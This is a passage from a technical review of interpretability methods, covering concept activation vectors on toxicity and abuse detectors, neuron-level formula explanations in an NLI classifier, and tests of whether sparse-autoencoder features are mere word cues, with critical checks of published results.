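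The test is also somewhat circular. If the head were exactly linear, with an abuse score of w · r + b for a tweet with embedding r, the rate along a CAV v would be w · v. This equals the mean abuse score of the five tweets behind the CAV, minus the constant b, so the test would largely measure whether the detector already gives those tweets high scores. Some of the reported spreads are too small for scores of only 0 and 1, so the real head is not exactly linear. But most spreads are close to what such scores would produce, so 0.32 means roughly that a third of the five-tweet averages push the score up. Running the detector on the 100 tweets and counting how many it flags would be a simpler check.

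### Degree of explicitness

Nejadgholi and colleagues adapted the method to score single texts. To measure how explicit a tweet is, they average its embedding with those of two randomly chosen explicit tweets and use the result as a CAV. They repeat this with many random pairs and take the mean TCAV score. The score stays near 1 if the tweet is explicit. An implicit or harmless tweet moves the vector away from the explicit tweets, which lowers the score.

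They chose new training data for the Wiki detector by picking the tweets with the lowest degree of explicitness from the 16,000 training tweets in EA. The usual alternative is to pick the tweets the detector is least confident about. F1 in the table combines precision and recall.

| Tweets added to Wiki | AUC on EA | F1 on EA | F1 on Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| 3,000 with lowest degree of explicitness | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
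| 4,000 with lowest confidence | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| All 16,000 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Selection by explicitness did better with fewer tweets and without harming performance on the original task. Its recall on EA was much higher and its precision slightly lower. The researchers chose the sizes, 3,000 and 4,000 tweets, by performance on the EA test set, which inflates both methods' scores. With 5,000 tweets, the two methods performed about equally.

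Training with all 16,000 tweets worked less well than training with 3,000, probably because the collections use different definitions of harmless. Rude tweets count as abusive in Wiki, but in EA they count as harmless unless they attack East Asians. Choosing tweets with a low degree of explicitness avoids much of this conflict, because the harmless tweets chosen tend to be ones the Wiki detector already classifies as harmless.

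It is less clear that the measure captures explicitness. The researchers found that the Wiki and Founta detectors label tweets with low explicitness scores harmless and those with high scores abusive, whatever the correct label. We would expect this if the degree of explicitness mostly duplicates the detector's abuse score. In that case, confidence is a poor baseline, because it is high at both ends of the scale. A better baseline is to select the tweets with the lowest abuse probability, which doesn't require concept vectors.

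### Sentiment and the people it describes

For the second study, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Procedural Fairness*, took a public toxicity classifier trained on 1.8 million news comments from the Civil Comments platform. Its developers had already tried to reduce its bias against identity groups. The researchers sorted adjectives into five levels of sentiment, 100 per level, and put each into the sentence "They are ___." They computed 100 CAVs per level, each the average of 50 sentences, and scored them on 1,000 random tweets. They then replaced "They" with other subjects. These are the scores for the label "toxicity":

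| Subject | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| These people | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| These things | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
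| Disabled people | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With "They", the "insult" label scored 0.92 for very negative words and 0.77 for negative words. The labels for obscenity, threats, identity attacks and sexual content stayed at or near zero for all five levels.

The worrying results are on the right of the table. Praise for gay or Black people raises the toxicity score for more than 90% of tweets. Here the plain average strengthens the finding, because the same adjectives score 0 after "These people", so the identity term must account for the difference. For disabled people, the classifier makes the opposite error, and its score hardly changes in response to negative statements.

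The zeros for "These things" are the best sign that the classifier does more than detect negative adjectives, although a zero again doesn't rule out a smaller effect. A direct check supports the main pattern. Adding the "They are" sentences to random tweets raised the average toxicity probability by 0.22 for very negative words, 0.12 for negative words and at most 0.01 for the rest.

Nejadgholi and colleagues also argue that TCAV can tell a coherent concept from an incoherent one. A mixture of very negative and very positive words raised the toxicity probability by 0.11, almost as much as merely negative words did, but its TCAV score was only 0.01, compared with 0.47 for the negative words. Averaging can explain both results without reference to coherence. The 0.11 rise is the average of 0.22 for very negative words and −0.01 for very positive ones. Positive words can barely lower a probability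 that is already close to zero, but they can cancel the negative words when the embeddings are averaged.

### When one concept settles the label

In the third study, from 2023, Nejadgholi and colleagues tested for false global sufficiency, where a detector gives the same label to every text that contains a concept, whatever the context. They compared three public detectors, named after their training data: Civil Comments (the classifier from the sentiment study), Jigsaw and TweetEval.

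Their yardstick is a challenge set in which every sentence describes a protected group in very negative terms. Half of the 280 sentences are hateful, and the other half denounce such statements, as in telling someone to stop calling a group disgusting. They plot accuracy against the decision threshold and define

false sufficiency = 1 − area under the accuracy curve

For a balanced set this reduces to something simpler. At threshold t, accuracy is half the share of hateful sentences with a probability above t, plus half the share of harmless sentences at or below t. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

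false sufficiency = ½ − ½ × (mean probability for hateful sentences − mean probability for harmless sentences)

Civil Comments scored 0.41, Jigsaw 0.40 and TweetEval 0.50. The gaps between the mean probabilities were therefore about 0.18, 0.20 and zero, so TweetEval gave denunciations of hate the same average probability as hate. A weakness of the formula is that a detector that gives every sentence a probability of 0.01 would also score 0.50, even though the concept would not be sufficient to make it predict abuse. The plotted probabilities rule this out, because all three detectors classify most sentences in both halves as abusive over a wide range of thresholds.

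A challenge set takes work to build, so the researchers wanted a measure based on concept vectors. The ordinary TCAV score can't do the job. Imagine that the context of a denunciation lowers the abuse score by 2. In one detector the negative word raises it by 0.1, and in another by 3. The word pushes the score up in both, so the TCAV score can be 1 for both, but only the second detector lets the word override the context. The researchers therefore add up the sizes of the positive rates:

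TCAV magnitude = (sum of S(x) over texts where S(x) > 0) / (number of texts)

The magnitude might reveal over-reliance because a concept must push the score strongly to override context. But it is a slope for a tiny step, and it depends on the detector's scale. Doubling all of a detector's scores doubles the magnitude without changing which label scores highest. Nejadgholi and colleagues therefore recommend the measure only for comparing classifiers, but a difference in scale can distort that comparison too.

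A newer variant of TCAV makes the score more stable but still gives little information about whether a concept can override the context. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces each yes-or-no vote with a smooth one, so that a rate near zero counts as about one half. The paper's recommended version first divides each rate by its uncertainty, which makes the vote a probability that the concept's influence is positive. A tiny positive rate therefore still counts as almost 1 if it is measured very precisely.

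### Did the two measures agree?

The researchers repeated the comparison for disgust, anger, sadness and fear, using groups such as doctors and football players in the challenge sentences.

| Concept | Civil, false sufficiency | Jigsaw, false sufficiency | TweetEval, false sufficiency | Civil, magnitude | Jigsaw, magnitude | TweetEval, magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group with negative emotion | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
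| Disgust | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Anger | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Sadness | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Fear | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

Both measures rank TweetEval worst every time, and Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the two measures lead to similar insights. But they rank the other two detectors in opposite orders for all four emotions. Civil Comments does worse than Jigsaw on the challenge set but better by magnitude. The mismatch is clearest for anger, where Civil Comments does almost as badly as TweetEval on the challenge set but has less than an eighth of TweetEval's magnitude.

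Three detectors are too few to validate a measure. Two unrelated measures would rank the same detector worst a third of the time, and the five rows are not independent tests, since they reuse the same detectors. A better test would train many detectors with known degrees of reliance on a concept. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) partly does this for images. It reports Captum's TCAV results for 13 classifiers, six of them controls, and a negative control failed.

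The concept examples are short sentences built from a template and a word list, while the comparison texts are random tweets. The 2023 study went back to fitting linear classifiers between the two, so its vectors may partly represent short sentences of the form "They are ___", much as the vector in the Captum tutorial may represent full stops. The sentiment study handled this problem better by testing neutral and positive words in the same template.

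Even without that flaw, the examples share little beyond their vocabulary. A vector built from them can test whether a negative word alone can trigger the label, but it is weak evidence that the detector represents the concept of anger or disgust. The lists also mix feelings with insults. "They are infuriated" reports an emotion, but "They are vile" is often abusive, and a good detector should react to it.

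The two studies of the Civil Comments classifier show how much these choices matter. Using plain averages and very negative adjectives after "They are", the researchers got a toxicity score of 0.87 and concluded that the classifier had learned negative sentiment. Using fitted classifiers and words of disgust in the same template, they got a TCAV score of 0.48 and concluded that the toxicity classifier was not significantly sensitive to negative emotion. Both the method and the word lists differed, so we can't tell from the published numbers which change was responsible.

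### Later bias tests with concept vectors

Recent work avoids some of these problems by taking concepts from records about people. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) examines two systems that grade learners' spoken English from 0 to 6. One applies BERT to a transcript, and the other uses Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, which also receives the audio. The concepts are speaker attributes such as gender and first language. The training data included 1,657 speakers.

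They measure sensitivity by the angle between the CAV and the gradient, so scale does not affect it. A value of 1 means no effect, and lower values mean that more of the concept raises the grade. In one layer of the Whisper grader, a linear classifier identified speakers' gender with 85% accuracy, but that information had almost no influence on the grade (sensitivity 1.02).

For Dutch speakers, the sensitivity in the last hidden layer of the BERT grader was 0.52, close to the 0.46 for speakers above a basic level of English. The Dutch speakers' human grades were also 0.82 points higher on average, so the vector probably represents good English in part, and the sensitivity is not clear evidence of bias. Comparing Dutch and other speakers with the same human grade would help separate bias from good English. Labroo and colleagues also note a very slight sensitivity against women in that layer,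 at 1.11. I think this is weak evidence, because the layer has only 20 coordinates, so the sensitivity for a random direction would typically differ from 1 by about 0.22.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, applied the idea to language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They moved an activation along a vector for race or gender, in steps scaled to the model's normal range, and fit a line to the resulting decisions. The slope is in units of the outcome, such as the conviction rate in a simulated trial, so its size is easier to interpret than a TCAV magnitude. Two race vectors built from different texts gave similar slopes for conviction in three models, for example 6.61 and 6.39 in Ministral-8B. In the legal model Saul-7B, the slopes were 19.66 and 4.62, which indicate bias in the same direction but differ in size by a factor of four,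 possibly because the two vectors came from different layers.

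## Describing what single neurons have learned

All the tests so far begin with a concept that someone chose, so they can't reveal a cue that nobody thought of. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) starts from the neurons instead. A person still supplies the elementary concepts, but a program searches for the logical formula combining them that best describes which inputs activate each neuron. In a classifier of sentence pairs, many of the resulting formulas were simple rules about words, such as whether the second sentence contains "nobody".

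### How the search works

1. Run a collection of inputs through the classifier and record the neuron's value for each. The neuron "fires" on an input if its value is above a threshold.
2. For every elementary concept, such as "the word 'sitting' occurs", mark the inputs that show it.
3. Score how well each concept matches the neuron, and keep the ten best.
4. Extend each of the ten with every elementary concept, using AND, OR and NOT, and score the new formulas.
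5. Keep the ten best again, and repeat until the formulas reach a set maximum length.

This is a beam search with a beam of 10. It saves the program from trying every possible formula, which would take far too long. The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (inputs where the neuron fires and the formula is true) / (inputs where at least one of the two holds)

Suppose a neuron fires on 500 inputs, a word occurs in 300, and 200 inputs are in both groups. The two groups together contain 500 + 300 − 200 = 600 inputs, so the IoU is 200/600, or 0.33. A second word occurs in 150 other inputs, and the neuron fires on 120 of those. Joining the words with OR adds 120 to the numerator and only 30 to the denominator, which raises the IoU to 320/630, or 0.51.

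Adding a word with OR raises the IoU if the ratio of new matches to new false alarms exceeds its current value. At an IoU of 0.33, a word that adds two matches for every five false alarms still raises it. Long formulas with low scores can therefore include words that fit the neuron poorly.

Network Dissection, a 2017 method for image classifiers by David Bau and colleagues, labels each neuron with the single concept that fits it best. Formulas that combine several concepts can correct its mistakes. It labelled one neuron in a scene classifier "bullring", but Mu and Andreas found that the neuron responds to sports fields other than football fields. Across that classifier's 512 neurons, allowing formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099.

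IoU is a reasonable choice of score because it penalises both descriptions that are too narrow and those that are too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that fires only on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Every picture that activates it shows an animal, so checking only those pictures cannot distinguish "animal" from "pet". It also fires on every dog, so checking only the dogs cannot distinguish "dog" from "pet". The IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". Only five of the 18 measures they examined, including IoU, passed two basic checks of this kind.

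### Neurons in a sentence-pair classifier

For text, Mu and Andreas chose natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a hypothesis. The premise "A man is playing a guitar" entails "A person is playing an instrument", contradicts "The man is asleep", and is neutral towards "The man is famous".

Their classifier was a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads each sentence once forwards and once backwards. It turns the premise and the hypothesis into vectors of 512 numbers each. It joins these two vectors, their coordinate-by-coordinate product and their difference into one vector of 2,048 numbers, which passes through two layers of 1,024 neurons. The researchers trained it on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,000 sentence pairs, and analysed the second layer on 10,000 validation pairs.

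The elementary concepts were the 2,000 most common words and the part-of-speech tags (such as "singular noun"), each with one version for the premise and one for the hypothesis. Four more concepts indicated whether the two sentences shared more than 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of their distinct words. An extra operator, NEIGHBORS, replaced a word with the five words closest to it in GloVe, a standard table of word vectors, so one step could add a group of related words.

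Mu and Andreas counted a neuron as firing whenever its value was above zero, and they analyzed only neurons that fired on at least 500 of the pairs. The counts of repeated formulas in their appendix add up to 76 neurons, so the overall results describe only a small part of the layer.

These are some of the formulas, each limited to five concepts. The last three columns give the weight that connects the neuron to each label's score.

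| Neuron | Main content of the formula | IoU | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | "nobody" in hypothesis | 0.465 | −0.117 | −0.053 | 0.047 |
| 15 | "eating", "sitting", "sleeping" or "sits" in hypothesis, without "sits" in premise | 0.239 | −0.083 | −0.059 | 0.086 |
| 133 | words like "couch", or "inside", "home", "indoors" or "eating", in hypothesis | 0.202 | −0.125 | −0.024 | 0.088 |
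| 870 | "man" in premise but not in hypothesis | 0.123 | −0.046 | −0.021 | 0.040 |
| 99 | more than 75% word overlap, no adjective in hypothesis | 0.118 | 0.043 | −0.029 | −0.021 |
| 302 | "for", "to", "home", "after" or "their" in hypothesis | 0.226 | −0.053 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| 362 | "outdoors", "outside", "near", "there" or "not" in hypothesis | 0.188 | 0.041 | −0.027 | −0.062 |
| 473 | noun in premise; no "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody" in hypothesis | 0.586 | 0.020 | 0.016 | −0.050 |

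Neurons 302 and 362 come from an appendix listing the first 25 reliably active neurons not already shown, so nobody picked them for being striking. Neuron 473 is the one the researchers marked "unclear".

Only the softmax function follows this layer, so a neuron's contribution to each class score is its value times its weight for that class. On one of its strongest examples, neuron 15 has a value of about 30, which adds 30 × 0.086 = 2.6 to the contradiction score and takes 30 × 0.083 = 2.5 off the entailment score. If nothing else changed, that would multiply the odds of contradiction against entailment by about 160. The neuron clearly affects such predictions, although its formula may not correctly describe what makes it fire.

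### Traces of how people wrote the data

The word rules match known quirks of SNLI. To build the corpus, crowd workers read a photo caption (the premise) and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues showed that this procedure left clues to the label, which they call annotation artefacts, in the hypotheses. A simple classifier that never saw the premise labelled 67% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

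Some of them may go back to a single example in the workers' instructions. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the sample entailment was that animals were outdoors. The sample neutral hypothesis gave the run a purpose, with puppies running "to catch a stick", and the sample contradiction had the pets sitting on a couch.

Neuron 362 responds to "outdoors" and pushes the model's prediction towards entailment. Neuron 302 responds to words that often introduce a purpose, such as "to" and "for", and pushes the prediction towards neutral. Neurons 15 and 133 respond to "sitting" and to words like "couch", and both push the prediction towards contradiction.

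Other artefacts come from quick ways of writing a sentence that fits the label. A negative word such as "nobody" easily produces a contradiction, and "sleeping" contradicts almost any activity in a photo. To write entailments, workers often seem to have deleted words from the caption. Gururangan and colleagues found that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of SNLI's entailment pairs, compared with 0.2% of the others. A neuron like number 99, which links high overlap to entailment, would therefore help a model predict SNLI's labels.

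Relying on word overlap is a lexical heuristic, a rule that considers which words appear or are shared and ignores what the sentences mean together. The overlap heuristic fails on pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied this heuristic in classifiers trained on MultiNLI, a later corpus with more kinds of text. They counted 2,158 training pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it.

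They then built HANS, a test set in which half of the pairs break this heuristic or one of two related ones. Four classifiers, including BERT, were almost always right when the heuristic led to the correct answer. When it led to the wrong answer, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 39% on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

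The problem therefore extended beyond BiLSTMs. *Augmenting NLP data to counter Annotation Artifacts for NLI Tasks* (Bhullar, 2023) also studied it in ELECTRA Small, another pretrained transformer. Mu and Andreas added evidence about where such rules might be located in a network. Behavioural tests like HANS cannot show whether a rule has its own neuron.

The gender neuron, 870, is harder to explain as an artefact. Gururangan and colleagues found that workers often removed gender from entailed sentences, writing "person" for "man". The formula is true for those pairs because "man" disappears from the hypothesis, but this neuron pushes towards contradiction. In its two published examples, a man in the premise becomes a woman in the hypothesis. In the first, a guy points at a giant blackberry and then a woman tears down a display. In the second, a man works with flowers and then women do. The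 formula is false for the first pair because the premise does not contain the word "man". The neuron may have learned something closer to "the people in the two sentences differ in gender", which would be a comparison of meanings and often a useful one.

### Adding a word to cause an error

If the classifier treats "nobody" as a sign of contradiction, adding the word to a hypothesis should cause a predictable mistake. Mu and Andreas took the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" and the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking", which the classifier correctly labelled entailment. They changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The correct label is now neutral, since the premise doesn't say whether anyone else is cooking, but the classifier switched to contradiction.

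For neuron 133, they added "near a couch" to the hypothesis "5 women sit around a table". The premise mentions no couch but doesn't rule one out, so the correct label again changed from entailment to neutral, but the classifier again predicted contradiction.

In two other examples, they changed the premise and left the cue in place. In one, the premise is that a woman reaches down into a golf hole while holding two golf balls, and the hypothesis is that she is sitting down. Removing the part about reaching makes the pair neutral, because she might then be sitting. The classifier still predicted contradiction, as expected if the word "sitting" was enough to produce that prediction.

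These examples are better evidence of use than a match between a neuron and a word, because the researchers changed the input and observed the prediction. But they constructed only four examples, all by hand. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) objected that this part of the paper had "no large-scale measurements". A proper test would add "nobody" to hundreds of hypotheses and compare the error rate with the rate after adding other words of similar frequency.

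They also don't isolate the neuron's effect. A new word can change all 1,024 neurons in the layer, and any of them could have caused the switch. It would have been easy to set neuron 39 to zero and see whether the prediction changed back. The error was also predictable without the neuron, because Gururangan and colleagues had listed "nobody" as a strong sign of contradiction two years earlier. The neuron analysis would be more valuable for a dataset whose artefacts no one had described.

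### How well the formulas fit

Most of the scores are low. If a neuron and its formula are active equally often, an IoU of 0.239 means that they coincide on 39% of those occasions, and the overlap neuron's 0.118 means 21%. One of that neuron's two published examples pairs "A woman in a light blue jacket is riding a bike" with "A women in a jacket riding a bike". These sentences share about half of their distinct words, well short of the 75% in the formula. The formula is therefore false for an input that strongly activates the neuron, which makes "high overlap" at best a rough description.

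The highest score in the table is no better as an explanation. The formula for neuron 473 requires a noun in the premise and the absence of three words from the hypothesis, which must be true of nearly all pairs, since the premises are photo captions. A formula that is always true has an IoU equal to the share of inputs on which the neuron fires, so it would score 0.59 for a neuron that fires on 59% of the pairs. The score of 0.586 therefore mostly shows that neuron 473 fires on more than half of the pairs. An IoU is informative only when compared with the neuron's firing rate.

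The figures for "nobody" also seem to conflict with the main analysis's rule that a neuron must fire on at least 500 pairs. The formula is true only when the hypothesis contains that word, so if neuron 39 met the rule, an IoU of 0.465 would require at least 0.465 × 500, or 233, hypotheses with "nobody". That many is implausible, because Gururangan and colleagues found that even the most frequent of SNLI's five most typical contradiction words appears in only 3.2% of contradictory hypotheses, which would be about 107 of the 10,000 pairs. The neuron probably fires on far fewer than 500 pairs. If so, its high IoU rests on few examples, and it affects few of the classifier's ordinary predictions.

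The vocabulary also limited the descriptions the program could find. Apart from parts of speech and overlap, it contained only words, so it had no concept for "the subject and object have changed places" or "the hypothesis adds a detail". A neuron that detected one of these would still have received a formula made of words, with a low IoU. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Mu and Andreas accept that the concepts one specifies define what "interpretability" means in such a study.

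A word formula that matches a neuron much better than the neuron's firing rate alone would allow is still real evidence of a word detector, whatever the vocabulary. The formulas in the appendix also match artefacts that other researchers had found independently. But the low scores leave most of the neurons' behaviour unexplained, and the unexplained part may not be lexical.

### Better explained but less accurate

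Mu and Andreas also measured the classifier's accuracy on the inputs where each neuron fires, and compared it with the neuron's IoU. In the scene classifier, accuracy tended to be higher for neurons with higher IoU (r = 0.31, with formulas of up to ten concepts), but in the NLI classifier it tended to be lower (r = −0.60, with formulas of up to three concepts). They suggest that concepts such as "house" and "river" are relevant to recognising a scene, while rules about single words are too simple for inference, so a neuron that fits such a rule reflects a spurious correlation.

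Part of this interpretation is doubtful. The validation pairs contain the same artefacts as the training pairs, so shortcuts should usually work on them. Gururangan and colleagues tested three NLI models on SNLI, and the best reached 93.4% accuracy on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly, but only 72.7% on the rest. Accuracy should therefore be high where a neuron responds to a typical artefact word.

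Firing rates might explain the negative correlation instead. With formulas of a single concept, the best match for 31 of the 76 neurons was a singular noun in the premise or in the hypothesis. Most pairs contain such a noun, so the IoU of these neurons largely reflects how often they fire. Neurons that fire rarely may fire mainly on clear-cut pairs, where the classifier's accuracy is high. For neurons that fire often, accuracy on the pairs where they fire will be close to the classifier's average. That would produce a negative correlation even if no neuron used a shortcut. It would also fit the researchers' observation that the correlation was strongest for short formulas. Comparing neurons with similar firing rates would help decide between the two explanations.

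### Better searches and wider vocabularies

Later work has improved several parts of the method, though mostly for images. A beam search can miss the best formula because it may discard concepts that are useful only in combination. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 inputs, and two concepts each occur in 2,000 inputs but occur together only in those 100. Each concept alone has an IoU of 0.05, but joined by AND they match the neuron perfectly. The search discards both if ten other concepts score above 0.05.

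La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give a method that computes the best formula in about the time a beam search takes. It estimates the highest score each partial formula could still reach and skips those that cannot lead to the best one. They report that when concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the formulas from beam search were not the best available. They tested only image networks and left transformers to future work. Beam search could well miss the best formula often in text, because every sentence contains many words and parts of speech at once.

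The threshold also discards information about how strongly a neuron activates. With a cut-off at zero, an activation of 0.1 counts the same as one of 40. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides a neuron's activations into ranges and finds a formula for each. In a text classifier, this could reveal a neuron that responds strongly to "sitting" and weakly to indoor scenes in general.

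La Rosa and Gilpin's *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) widens the vocabulary by letting users name any visual concept and having a segmentation model mark where it appears. A language model could similarly label sentence pairs for concepts such as "swapped subject and object".

Most recent work on language models has given up fixed lists. According to Feldhus and Kopf, the usual method is to show a large language model the text fragments that activate a neuron most strongly and ask it for a description. In the 2023 study that introduced this approach, GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. To test each description, a language model used it to predict the neuron's activations. Only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Free wording allows descriptions that a fixed list would exclude, but a neuron may have no simple meaning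 to describe. Feldhus and Kopf add that a high score might reflect the predicting model's skill at finding patterns as well as the quality of the description.

### Testing descriptions on new texts

Mu and Andreas scored their formulas on the same pairs they had used to find them. With more than 4,000 elementary concepts to choose from, some matches will be accidental, and Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing explanations on separate data. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), 79% of randomly chosen sparse autoencoder units received a rule, but only 26% passed a test on held-out data.

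In *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025) labeled neurons in a news classifier and tested the labels on new texts. The classifier is an LSTM that sorts articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech with 90% accuracy, and its last hidden layer has 64 neurons. To label each neuron, they collected the articles that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum, picked out the most characteristic words, and converted these into nouns from the dictionary WordNet. GPT-4 then wrote 20 sentences containing the neuron's concepts and 20 without them. The researchers considered a label confirmed if at least 80% of the sentences with the concepts activated the neuron strongly.

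Fifty-three neurons could be evaluated. Tests on half of the new sentences confirmed 31 labels, and tests on the other half confirmed 25 of those. For 23 of the 25, activations were significantly higher on sentences containing the concepts.

The labels are still word lists, and they closely follow the four news categories. Seven of the 25 neurons have the label "Iraq, Baghdad, Gaza Strip", and most of the others concern sport, software or companies. A neuron with the first label may respond to world news in general, which in this dataset often mentioned Iraq. Sentences about other world news, such as an election in Brazil, would help show whether the neuron responds specifically to the places in its label. But the comparison sentences only had to lack the neuron's concepts and could come from any category.

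For 15 of the 25 neurons, the published statistics also cannot all be true of the same 20 sentences. The test scores imply that every sentence with the concepts activated the neuron more than every sentence without them. But the reported percentages imply that at least one sentence without the concepts passed the activation threshold while some sentences with them did not.

### Switching neurons off

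Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as causal proof. A more direct test is to suppress the neurons and measure the effect. *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) did this in BERT-type models, with 6 to 20 neurons linked to social stereotypes at a time. It measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the text. In the base models, suppression raised perplexity by an average of 70–130% on prompts about the stereotypes, and usually by less than 40% on control prompts.

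This is good evidence that those neurons matter more for the stereotypes than for other text. The evidence is weaker for versions of BERT that had been trained further, where the average increases were 97–188% for stereotype prompts and 69–147% for controls, so the ranges overlap widely. Suppressing a neuron also removes its responses to everything else, which is a problem if it has several unrelated functions.

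Describing neurons one at a time misses concepts that are spread over several. For example, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* shows that the tokens on which two units both fire can form a clear concept that neither unit isolates alone, sometimes even when a language model finds nothing in common between the two units. A search like Mu and Andreas's would describe each unit separately and could give both a low score. One could run the same search on the overlap of two neurons, but 1,024 neurons form 523,776 pairs, and a concept may involve more than two neurons.

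## Checking whether a learned concept is only a word cue

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature can combine any number of neurons, but it can still respond to only one word, as the "nobody" neuron did, even when its label names a much broader concept.

A word cue can enter at three points. First, the model may have learned a shortcut from its training data, as models trained on SNLI did with "nobody". In that case, the explanation correctly describes a flaw in the model.

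A learned concept may also look like a word cue because the extraction method missed the rest of what the classifier uses. For example, a classifier might recognise many forms of praise by combining many directions, while the only SAE feature close to praise responds to the word "superb". An explanation based on that feature would make the classifier look cruder than it is.

Finally, a person or a labelling model may have given a word cue a name that is too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature automatically labelled "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to fit this label did not activate the feature, which actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reports that automatic explanations tend to be too broad. The problem predates SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion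 for BERT* (2021), the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT's final layer suggested different meanings depending on which collection of text they came from.

Ordinary interpretability scores may not reveal that a learned concept is only a word cue. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with partly random directions or activation patterns scored 0.87 for interpretability, almost as high as the 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

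### Three tests for a feature called "praise"

Suppose an SAE feature in a film-review classifier has the label "praise", and the words that activate it most are "superb", "brilliant" and "moving". Three kinds of text can help to show what it responds to:

| Test text | If the feature activates | If it stays inactive |
|---|---|---|
| A weather report with the three words inserted | The words are enough, even where they make no sense | The words alone are not enough, though a longer phrase or a grammatical pattern might be |
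| A glowing review, paraphrased without the words ("I went back to see it again the next day") | The feature responds to more than these words | It needs the words, or the paraphrase lost the praise |
| A natural sentence with the words but no praise ("The critics who called this superb and moving must have seen another film") | The name "praise" is too broad | The feature can tell praise from a mere mention of the words, at least here |

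A feature that tracks praise should activate only on the paraphrase. One that activates on all three texts responds to both praise and particular words.

The tests need controls. Inserting any three words can disturb a text, so the weather report also needs a version with three unrelated words. The paraphrases need checking too, to confirm that they keep the meaning and don't change too much else. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports on rewrites that each targeted one feature. For two of the six features targeted most often in one SAE's rewrites, other active features changed more than the target did.

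These tests check the feature, and the classifier's label helps show whether the model has the same weakness. If the feature activates on the sentence about the critics and the classifier labels it positive, the classifier has probably learned a shortcut. If the label is correctly negative, the classifier has information that the feature doesn't capture. A probe trained on texts where the three words are equally common with and without praise can then help locate the mistake. If the probe detects praise, the model encodes praise and the SAE failed to isolate it. If it doesn't, renaming the feature may be enough.

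It also helps to check the texts used to find the feature. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an SAE on a language model's high-reward and low-reward solutions and found features that separated the two. But a simple classifier using word and phrase counts also separated them, with an AUC of 0.75 on held-out texts. One difference was that 99% of the high-reward solutions contained a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. A feature that separates these sets might therefore represent good reasoning or just a finished answer.

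### Reasoning features and three inserted tokens

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough tests of this kind in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* Several research groups had named SAE features after reasoning because the features were more active on reasoning than on other text. Ma and colleagues call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

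- **Reasoning specificity:** it activates reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation:** it does not activate on other text just because that text contains typical phrases such as "therefore".
- **Semantic invariance:** it stays stable when a paraphrase changes the wording and style but keeps the logic.

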